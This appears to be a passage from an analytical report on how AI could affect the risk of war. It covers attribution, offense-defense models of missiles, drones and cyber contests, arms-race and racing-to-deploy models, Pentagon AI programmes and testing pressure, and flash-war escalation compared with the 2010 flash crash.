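AI makes it harder to tell a group's attack from a state's. Anthropic says that the sophistication of a cyberattack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, so a victim may mistake an attack by a few criminals for a government's. Cheap drones raise a similar problem because groups and states can build them from the same civilian parts. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities. The Houthis claimed the attack, but UN investigators concluded that the weapons had not come from Yemen. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran but did not respond with air strikes on it. In a disease outbreak, officials might not know at first whether there had been an attack.

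Some armed groups want a war. In June 1982 gunmen from the Abu Nidal organisation, a bitter enemy of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), shot Israel's ambassador in London, Shlomo Argov. Three days later Israel invaded Lebanon to destroy the PLO. Israeli intelligence had identified the gunmen correctly, but Israel's government had long planned the invasion and wanted a reason to launch it, so better attribution would not have prevented the invasion.

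## Whether AI favours attack or defence

An incident is more likely to lead to war if the governments involved expect to gain by attacking. Jervis argued that both sides have a reason to strike early when attacking is easy, and Van Evera later argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

The harm may not rise steadily as the advantage shifts from defence to attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since modest forces then keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be small and quick and do less damage. States do worst in between, because they need large forces to deter each other and any wars that break out are large. If the model is right, AI could do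 a lot of harm by partly eroding a large defensive advantage.

### Cheap attack and the advantage of striking first

Jervis counted the advantage of moving first as part of the offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, separated it from the relative cost of attack and defence, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, follow them. One of these factors can favour attack while the other favours defence.

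Shahed-type drones make attack cheap but give little advantage to the side that strikes first. Russia can launch hundreds in a night, but they do not disarm Ukraine, which makes its own drones in many places. In 1967 Egypt could have defended its air force cheaply, but Israel gained a great deal by striking first. Concrete shelters would have cost far less than the aircraft they protected. Egypt built shelters after the war, but it had begun the war with most of its aircraft in the open, and Israel destroyed them on the first morning.

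### The salvo model

A simple calculation shows how large the advantage of striking first can be. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out a model of warships firing missiles at each other:

units lost = (attacking shots − interceptions) ÷ hits needed to put one unit out of action

The result cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of units the defender has. Suppose each side has 10 ships, and two hits put a ship out of action.

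| Shots per attacking ship | Interceptions per defending ship | Shots that get through | Ships lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

If each attacking ship fires five shots instead of four, the defending fleet loses all its ships instead of half. The defenders can stop a four-shot salvo completely if each of their ships intercepts one more shot.

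Timing can also change the outcome. If both fleets fire five shots per ship at the same moment, both are destroyed. If one fires first, it destroys the other and loses nothing. Even with four shots per ship, the first salvo puts five ships out of action, and the five survivors can fire only 20 shots at a fleet able to intercept 30. With three shots per ship, firing first gains nothing. Naval planners call a successful first salvo "firing effectively first". CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* explores this idea with the same equations.

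AI could change several of these numbers. Better guidance raises the number of well-aimed shots, better fire control raises the number of interceptions, and better sensors help a fleet find the enemy first. A software update could make any of these improvements without any change visible by satellite, so two governments might each be unsure whether nobody would gain by firing or whoever fired first would win.

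Hughes concluded that outcomes become less stable as a force's firepower grows relative to the damage it can survive. In the last row of the table, for example, both shots and interceptions are double those in the second row, and the losses double too. He also found that having more ships is the most consistent advantage. A fleet with half as many ships as its enemy needs twice the firepower, defences and toughness per ship to match it.

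The model assumes that hits spread evenly over the targets and that each ship adds the same firepower. Hughes warned that the model cannot forecast a battle, because nobody knows the right numbers beforehand. A naval officer whose work he cites found that simple equations could reproduce past battles, but only with figures observed in the fighting.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Prices and production matter more in a drone campaign, which can last for years, than in a missile exchange at sea, which may end in minutes. The cost of destroying a drone is roughly the price of one shot divided by the probability that it hits, plus a share of the cost of radars and crews.

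An Iranian Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 by CSIS's estimate. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*, and the newest cost about $5 million, according to Delo.ua's *Каждые 100 сбитых баллистических ракет могут стоить Украине еще $1 млрд*. The drone's price is uncertain. An academic in Tehran told Phenomenal World (2026) that it costs about $4,000, which the magazine could not verify, while Ukrainian analysts cited by UA.News' *Ukrainian Sting interceptors destroyed more than 15,000 Russian drones in one year* (2026) put Russia's version at around $70,000.

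Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500. Its maker told Fox News that it succeeds 90% of the time, up from 70% the previous autumn. Against the faster jet drones, Delo.ua assumes that half the shots hit, whether from a $10,000 interceptor drone or a $20,000 small missile. American forces normally fire at least two missiles at each target, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*.

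| Defence | Price per shot | Shots per kill | Cost of shots per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting against a propeller drone | $2,500 | 1.1 | $2,800 |
| Jet interceptor against a jet drone | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Small missile against a jet drone | $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 |
| Pair of Patriots, if at least one hits | $4 million | 2 | $8 million |

In Delo.ua's example, radars, crews and maintenance add perhaps $4,000 to the cost of each kill. Even so, an interceptor drone costs less than most estimates of the target drone's cost, whereas two Patriot missiles cost over 200 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed.

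The comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit, and a $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station. Running out of missiles is a bigger problem than their cost. By late March, a month into the war with Iran, Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriots, according to a US research institute cited by El Cronista. American forces fired few if any Patriots at drones, by CSIS's estimate, and relied on air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $47.1 billion by mid-October, including about $29 billion to replace munitions.

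Every Patriot fired at a drone leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop. Ukraine intercepted only about 15% of Russia's ballistic missiles in July 2026, according to Steptoe's *Ukraine's Air Defense Disadvantage* (2026). President Zelensky has said Ukraine receives about 12 Patriot missiles a month. In October, the United States approved the sale of 500 more, but Delo.ua reports that deliveries may not start until the last quarter of 2030.

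If defenders shoot down some of an attacker's drones, each one that gets through costs the attacker the price of one drone divided by the share that survives.

| Share shot down | Cost of each $70,000 drone that gets through |
|---|---|
| 55% | $156,000 |
| 80% | $350,000 |
| 95% | $1.4 million |

These are roughly Ukraine's shoot-down rates for jet drones in September, jet drones in early December and propeller drones now, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). If the jets cost about $70,000, Ukraine more than doubled what Russia pays for each hit in under three months. But F-16 fighters account for 40% of the jet drones shot down, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief said that air-to-air missiles for them are in short supply, so the recovery depends partly on expensive weapons and human pilots. Ukraine can design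 interceptors to match jets flying at up to 650 km/h, but a member of parliament's defence committee told NV (*Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026) that mass-producing them cheaply is hard.

Very little of this is clearly due to AI. The Sting's makers credit experience and better ground control systems for its higher success rate. AI would most plausibly help by raising the hit rate of cheap interceptors. If the $10,000 interceptor hit 80% of the time instead of 50%, the average cost of interceptors per kill would fall from $20,000 to $12,500. A comparable improvement in attack drones' ability to evade interceptors would raise that cost again.

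The United States has already copied Ukraine's approach. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in March that the United States was sending Merops interceptor drones, which cost under $20,000 each, to the war with Iran. In July Lockheed Martin announced a cheaper Patriot missile (Sampson, 2026).

### When both sides spend more

The prices of attack and defence describe a contest at one moment. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the advantage shifts as both sides invest more, which matters for AI because software can multiply effort at little expense. They argue that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

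When a defender can fortify only part of a border, an attacker can concentrate on a gap, so more troops on both sides mean a bigger breakthrough. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further investment favours the defence. In 1940 Germany attacked France around the end of the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds some at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed.

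| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

AI tools that take both sides from 10 flaws to 50 therefore help attackers, and tools that take them from 50 to 90 help defenders. If both sides use similar AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which also helps defenders. But the calculation assumes nobody adds new flaws, although companies constantly change their software. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), another theoretical model, gives a result less favourable to defenders. The more a defender has invested in AI, the more an attacker gains from each extra unit of its own AI, so a defender's early lead can shrink as the defender spends more.

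Missile defence probably does not follow the same curve. Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles at a ship, the defender fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor hits 70% of the time. Both interceptors miss 9% of the missiles, so nine get through. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, 18 get through. The defender can never cover every gap, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall would interfere with one another.

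Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure whether drone swarms favour attack or defence. Larger swarms would probably help attackers first. But defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so a defender might eventually fill the air around what it is protecting with them.

### AI attacking and defending computers

The best test of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence is a set of contests that Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cybersecurity AI*. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team used one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to break into its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their machines, while the attackers started with only a network address.

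Defending agents fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 attempts, while attacking agents gained access 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But some fixes broke services the machine was supposed to provide. Only 23.9% of the defenders fixed a flaw and kept all the services running, and 15.2% also kept the attackers out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

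The contests provide no evidence that AI attackers have a built-in advantage, but they do not establish that the two sides are equal either. With so few matches, the data are compatible with attackers succeeding 22 percentage points more often than defenders who kept their services running, or 14 points less often. Each match lasted only 15 minutes, which cut short many attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far behind current models. The strict measure of defence is harsh because it requires the defender to have fixed something. A network's owner mostly cares about whether anyone breaks in, and nobody did in 33 of the 46 attempts.

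Real defenders are often much slower than these agents. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Such organisations have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes them worth attacking too. The argument that investment eventually favours defenders holds only if they invest. In the table above, an attacker who finds 50 flaws against a defender who looks for none has 50 zero-days, twice as many as against an equal opponent.

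Their forecast fits the autumn of 2026, when AI-assisted attackers succeeded mostly through weaknesses that ordinary good practice would have closed. So far, AI has therefore widened the security gap between well-run and badly run networks, which is bad for countries whose water companies and hospitals run their networks badly.

### RAND's four competitions

AI could also change which kinds of forces win. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and attack versus defence in cyberspace. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the report's reasoning in detail.

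To examine quantity, RAND analysts compare 300 excellent autonomous fighters with 950 cheaper ones. Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, measures a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If the better aircraft are nine times as lethal, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, against 950², or 902,500, and the cheaper force wins with about 300 aircraft left. The better aircraft would win if they were 11 times as lethal, but the analysts treat nine as about the largest advantage one side could have over a sophisticated enemy. They base that figure on a comparison of the Me 262, Germany's first jet fighter, with the American P-51 Mustang.

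Large forces are also becoming cheaper. A crewed Chinese J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 200 J-20s would cost about as much as 950 robotic fighters. AI removes the cost of training pilots and keeping them alive, and the aircraft can be stored like missiles. However, the square law applies only if every aircraft can reach the fight, which is doubtful for cheap aircraft with short ranges. A large, scattered force would be harder to destroy in one strike, so striking first would gain less.

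The analysts expect AI to help a side hide its forces as much as it helps the other side find them. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. They note that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. That may matter less in practice, because software often finds good enough answers to such problems. Their stronger point is that AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Hiding protects a defender's forces, including its nuclear weapons, from a first strike, but it can also conceal preparations for a surprise attack.

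They expect command to stay mixed, with senior officers setting goals and local units deciding how to meet them, because each level knows things the other does not. They argue that AI could help cyber defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws. But an attacker who took over a defender's AI security system would gain access to everything it protects. All four conclusions rest on argument and simple models, so they are more useful for deciding what armies should test than for predicting what will happen.

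### The balance in each domain

| Domain | Which side has the cheaper task now | Does striking first help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground fighting | Defence | Less than it used to |
| Propeller drones against cities | Defence, where cheap interceptors are available | Little |
| Jet drones against cities | Attack, though its lead is shrinking | Little |
| Ballistic missiles | Attack | Yes, against exposed bases and launchers |
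| Missile combat at sea | Unclear | Yes, often decisively |
| Well-run computer networks | Unclear, possibly defence | Sometimes |
| Badly run computer networks | Attack | Sometimes |
| Biological weapons | Probably attack | Unclear |

The strongest evidence comes from years of fighting on the ground and in the air in Ukraine. Drones have made it hard for either army to mass vehicles for an assault, which favours the defender. But drones also make it easy to hit distant cities, so an attacker can easily damage a country that it would struggle to conquer. Similarly, Iran's drones damaged power plants and American bases, Fortune (2026) reported, but they could not stop the bombing of Iran.

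The ratings for the sea and for biological weapons are much less certain. No two modern fleets have exchanged large missile salvos, so the claim that firing first gives an advantage is based on Hughes's equations. For biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a single study suggesting that attack already has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

Missile combat between fleets and air bases is the most worrying case, because the side that fires second could lose its weapons before it can use them. More interceptors would reduce this danger, as would spreading aircraft and missiles across more ships and airfields. AI that finds targets faster would increase it unless the targets also became better at hiding.

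## How rivalry pushes states to deploy AI early

Governments have to decide how quickly to field military AI before they know how well it works or whether it favours attackers. If a government waits to find out, its rival may field the technology first. Two kinds of model describe this pressure. Lewis Fry Richardson's equations describe how much rivals arm, and game-theoretic models describe whether they finish testing a weapon before they field it.

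### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the result. If x and y are the arms of two countries, then:

yearly change in x = ky − ax + g

yearly change in y = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure how much the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. The constants g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

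Suppose a and b are 0.5, g and h are 10, and each country starts with 50 units of arms. If k and l are 0.4, each country begins by adding 5 units a year (0.4 × 50 − 0.5 × 50 + 10). The additions shrink as costs mount, and both countries level off at 100 units. If k and l are 0.6, each country begins by adding 15 units a year, and the additions keep growing.

| Years | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.4 | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.6 |
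|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 70 | 147 |
| 10 | 82 | 308 |
| 20 | 93 | 1,008 |

The arms race settles at a stable level if ab is greater than kl and escalates without limit if ab is smaller. Here ab is 0.25, so the race settles in the first case, where kl is 0.16, and escalates in the second, where kl is 0.36.

In a race that settles, the final level is proportional to the grievances, so halving them would lower it from 100 to 50. Removing them would not stop a runaway race. Even contented countries can race if they start with enough arms. If g and h are −10 and k and l are 0.6, two countries that start above 100 units arm without limit, while two that start below 100 disarm. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, describes this case and reports Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

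A third country makes an arms race harder to stabilise. If three countries each react at 0.4 to each of the other two, the total reaction of 0.8 exceeds the brake of 0.5 and the race escalates without limit, even though a race between any two of them would stabilise.

Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the years before the First World War, when the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Each yearly increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which spending exceeded £195 million. But the fit rests on four data points, and the same line would put the four countries' budgets in 1918 at about 13 times their 1913 level. Smith points out that accelerating budgets can also come from pressures inside each country,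 such as a powerful arms industry, or from a shared response to a third country. Later studies found little evidence that the model's coefficients are stable. India and Pakistan fitted the model fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

The model is therefore poor at forecasting. It is more useful for working out which changes would make a race harder to stop.

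### What AI might do to the coefficients

AI could weaken the brake, because an army that has paid for one guidance program can copy it onto thousands of drones. In the example above, if k and l stay at 0.4, cutting a and b from 0.5 to 0.39 makes the race run away. Some of the brake remains because drones, chips and data centres still cost money. Copying may also strengthen the reaction, because an army can answer a rival's software with an update in weeks but needs years to answer a new warship.

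Governments may also misjudge each other's strength, because satellites cannot detect improvements in software. If each government overestimates the other's capability by 50%, a reaction of 0.4 has the same effect as one of 0.6, and a race that would have levelled off grows without limit. Governments can also underestimate their rivals, in which case they arm less.

Governments' goals also matter. Richardson considered a version of his arms race model in which each country reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That race always settles, however strongly the countries react, because the gap closes. He thought this version was inadequate because real arms races do happen. Still, it suggests that two governments content with parity are safer than two that each want a lead.

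### Testing longer or fielding sooner

Richardson's equations leave out the quality of weapons. Suppose states A and B each have a new AI targeting system that needs another year of tests. A state that fields its system a year before its rival gains 3, and the rival loses 3. A state that fields an untested system also loses 2 because of its faults.

| | B tests longer | B fields sooner |
|---|---|---|
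| **A tests longer** | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +1 |
| **A fields sooner** | A +1, B −3 | A −2, B −2 |

If B tests, A does better by fielding (1 instead of 0). If B fields, A still does better by fielding (−2 instead of −3). The same is true for B, so both field early and end up worse off than if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

The result holds only if the benefit of a head start exceeds the harm from faults. If faults lowered a state's payoff by 4 instead of 2, testing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Officials therefore have to estimate the harm from faults before they have run the tests that would reveal them. The result also assumes that the two states cannot make a deal and verify compliance. States that face the same choice repeatedly could respond to a rival's shortcut by taking one themselves. That threat would discourage both sides from skipping tests,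 but only if each could see how thoroughly the other tests.

Pressure to skip checks can arise without a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a civilian economy in which AI keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking the results still takes scarce human time. At some point, firms can profit by deploying systems that nobody has verified. An army that adds AI tools faster than it adds reviewers faces similar incentives.

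### More competitors and better information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

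A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
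| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The danger rises with the number of teams because each has a smaller chance of winning. A team suffers the consequences of cutting safety only if it wins, so a team that will probably lose has less reason to be careful.

Information raises the danger because teams can react to a close race only if they know it is close. If every team knows where it stands, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

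Extra competitors can make the race safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, only the winner's safety matters, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Those assumptions may suit a race for a decisive strategic advantage, but they suit most military AI badly. An army that fields good interceptors second still benefits from them, and a faulty drone mostly harms the people near it. The finding on information also assumes that uninformed teams make balanced guesses about their rivals. Governments that assume the worst, as in the example of the 50% overestimate,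 would benefit little from ignorance.

### Announced and fielded programmes

American policy now openly argues for racing to deploy military AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". It requires the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven leading projects would develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain. Another, Swarm Forge, would find new ways of fighting with AI.

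On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would deploy AI on its networks for secret and more highly classified data. The AI may be put to "lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and that the announcements gave no start dates or payments. Anthropic was not on the list after a dispute over limits on military use, although its Claude models were already running on classified networks as part of Maven. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that officials in September expected to finish moving all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

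The Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, is much further along. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used it within nine months of its launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. They use it mostly for planning, logistics and paperwork.

Britain has also announced more than it has fielded. It has access to Ukraine's battlefield data, a set that The Jerusalem Post puts at 5 million labelled images. The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding and starts with pilot projects. One of these turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British bases from protesters and spies, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. In late August Britain was only "considering" using the data to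 identify targets, a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Cole and Wilkinson report that the British government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

More countries are joining the race. Bego (2026) estimates in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with AI and autonomous drones attracting large sums. Bego argues that fear of depending on American or Chinese technology is pushing Europe, South Korea and others to develop their own. Extra competitors make a race more dangerous in Richardson's model and in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

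China publishes little about its military AI. In February 2025 Norinco, a state arms company, showed a military vehicle that it said ran on software from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and a parade in Beijing that September displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. China chooses what to display, and these displays don't show how many of the systems work or which units have them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is also little evidence of how its systems perform in combat. Its analysts follow American programmes closely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a study of the limits on American military AI, appeared within six weeks of the May agreements.

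Russia has less money and a much smaller AI industry than the United States or China, yet it has fielded drones that very probably choose their own targets. Because of jamming at the front, delaying their use would put Russia at a disadvantage.

| Programme | Announced | Fielded or in use |
|---|---|---|
| US classified networks | Agreements with eight companies | Maven, and early use of replacement models |
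| US unclassified work | Access for about three million people | 1.7 million users by August 2026 |
| British use of Ukrainian data | Joint development of military AI | Pilot projects |
| Chinese uncrewed systems | Vehicles, aircraft and submarines on display | Numbers and quality unclear |
| Russian attack drones | Swarms managed by a larger aircraft | V2U and Molniya drones in combat |

### Pressure on testing

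Hegseth's memo lists testing, evaluation and certification among possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate when they slow fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It requires the department to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, but not how often they fail. The memo also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which could mean AI that does not do quite what its users intend, or officials who do not all agree.

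Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks". In May 2025, he had ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff by about half.

Other evidence points towards caution. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing. Security testing mainly protects data, however, and does not establish that the answers are right. Both the House and Senate drafts of the 2026 defence authorisation act called for teams to oversee and assess AI models, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Senator Warren's office complained in July, in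 its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in its contracts. The documents show that officials have permission to shorten testing, but not that they have done so for a particular weapon.

A government can cut testing of military equipment for reasons that an arms agreement would not remove. Under schedule pressure, developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. In April 2000 that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes the programme's manager blaming a funding deadline. No rival was about to field a similar aircraft.

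### Is "arms race" the wrong name?

Scharre argues that the competition in military AI is not an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military budgets in an arms race grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. American spending on military AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre also argues that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon, and he prefers to call the competition a security dilemma.

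Current budgets only partly support him. The Pentagon sought $961.6 billion for 2026, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). That $33.7 billion is 3.5% of the total, and much of it is not for AI. But if AI spending had reached about $9 billion, roughly a quarter of that amount, it would have grown by 10% a year since 2020. AI is still a small part of the budget, but spending on it may well be growing at arms-race speed.

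Wallace's test applies to whole military budgets. World military spending reached $2.88 trillion in 2025, up 41% in a decade, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. That is about 3.5% a year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 spending rose 5.7% in the United States, 7% in China, 17% in Europe and 38% in Russia. By Wallace's standard, Russia and its European neighbours were in an arms race that year and the United States and China were not. Neither the Russian nor the European figure measures an AI race, because Russia's budget pays for a war and Europe's pays for much besides AI.

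AI could also raise military spending outside AI budgets. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that an army able to find more targets will want more missiles to hit them. The US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk production after the war with Iran, in which the United States struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. The article acknowledges that there is no evidence that AI caused the higher demand.

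Russia and Ukraine are clearly in an arms race over drones and interceptors, in the looser, everyday sense of the term. The case is weaker for the United States and China. Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "AI arms race", but American companies also want the contracts, and officials may invoke a rival to speed up a slow bureaucracy. Scharre's more important point holds whether or not "arms race" is the right term. He warned that talk of a race could itself persuade governments to cut testing, and the memo cites the race as a reason to do so.

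### Does competition make weapons more reliable?

A general who expects to fight wants reliable weapons. Scharre notes that armed forces often build equipment to tougher standards than civilian firms do, and want to keep control of their own forces. A contributor to *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, similarly objected that teams need some safety to be effective at all. The loss from faults in the payoff table may therefore be greater than 2.

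War can expose a weapon's faults quickly, as it did with Ukraine's new generation of interceptors in July 2026, but sometimes the process takes longer. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the navy had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode. Crews complained from the start, but the navy's weapons bureau blamed them, and the main faults were not fixed until late 1943.

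Competition works best on weapons that armies use often, because frequent use shows how reliable they are. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an army needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Russia launched almost that many jet drones in August 2026. A system that warns of a nuclear attack may face no real attack in decades, so its makers have to rely on simulations. Frequent updates make testing harder. If each new model needs its own 3,000 trials and a newer one arrives every 30 days, testers would have to run 100 trials a day to finish before the next replacement.

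Armies also learn fastest from faults that hurt them. A drone that misses a tank wastes money and may get soldiers killed, so its users have good reason to report the fault. A fault that kills civilians in another country, such as the outdated record at Minab, does the attacker much less harm on the battlefield, and the people who see the result may have no way to report it.

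## Automated forces reacting to each other

Some faults appear only when two rivals' systems meet. Neither army can test its software against the other's, so both may not learn how the systems interact until a crisis. The worst outcome would be a "flash war", in which automated forces answer each other's attacks so quickly that a small clash becomes a large one before anyone can stop it.

Suppose two states patrol the same strait with uncrewed ships and aircraft. Each fears losing its forces while it waits for a human decision, so each lets its software return fire. A ship's software mistakes a rival drone's turn for an attack and shoots the drone down. The rival's software fires at the ship, and the first side's software counts this as a new attack and fires several missiles back. After the first mistake, every system does what its designers intended. Meanwhile, the commanders are reading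 out-of-date reports. Either side could switch off its automatic replies, but if it did so alone, it would stop shooting while the other's missiles were still arriving.

Some American writers call fighting at this pace "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity". The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that handing control to machines would be dangerous even if competition made it seem necessary, because people might lose control over escalation.

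### The 2010 flash crash

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies the trading records and quotes the official report by staff of the two American market regulators.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The group's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms were soon selling too, rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

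The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). Then the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest as prices rose. The rule it followed had helped to cause the crash, but did little harm once other buyers returned.

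The official report traced the crash to this large automated sale on a day when traders were already nervous. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. *Preventing a flash war*, a 2025 article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, calls those traders' programs the "primary drivers", a stronger claim than the trading records support. People may also have played a larger part than the report suggested. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with 22 crimes in 2015, including placing, before the crash, thousands of orders that he planned to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to two.

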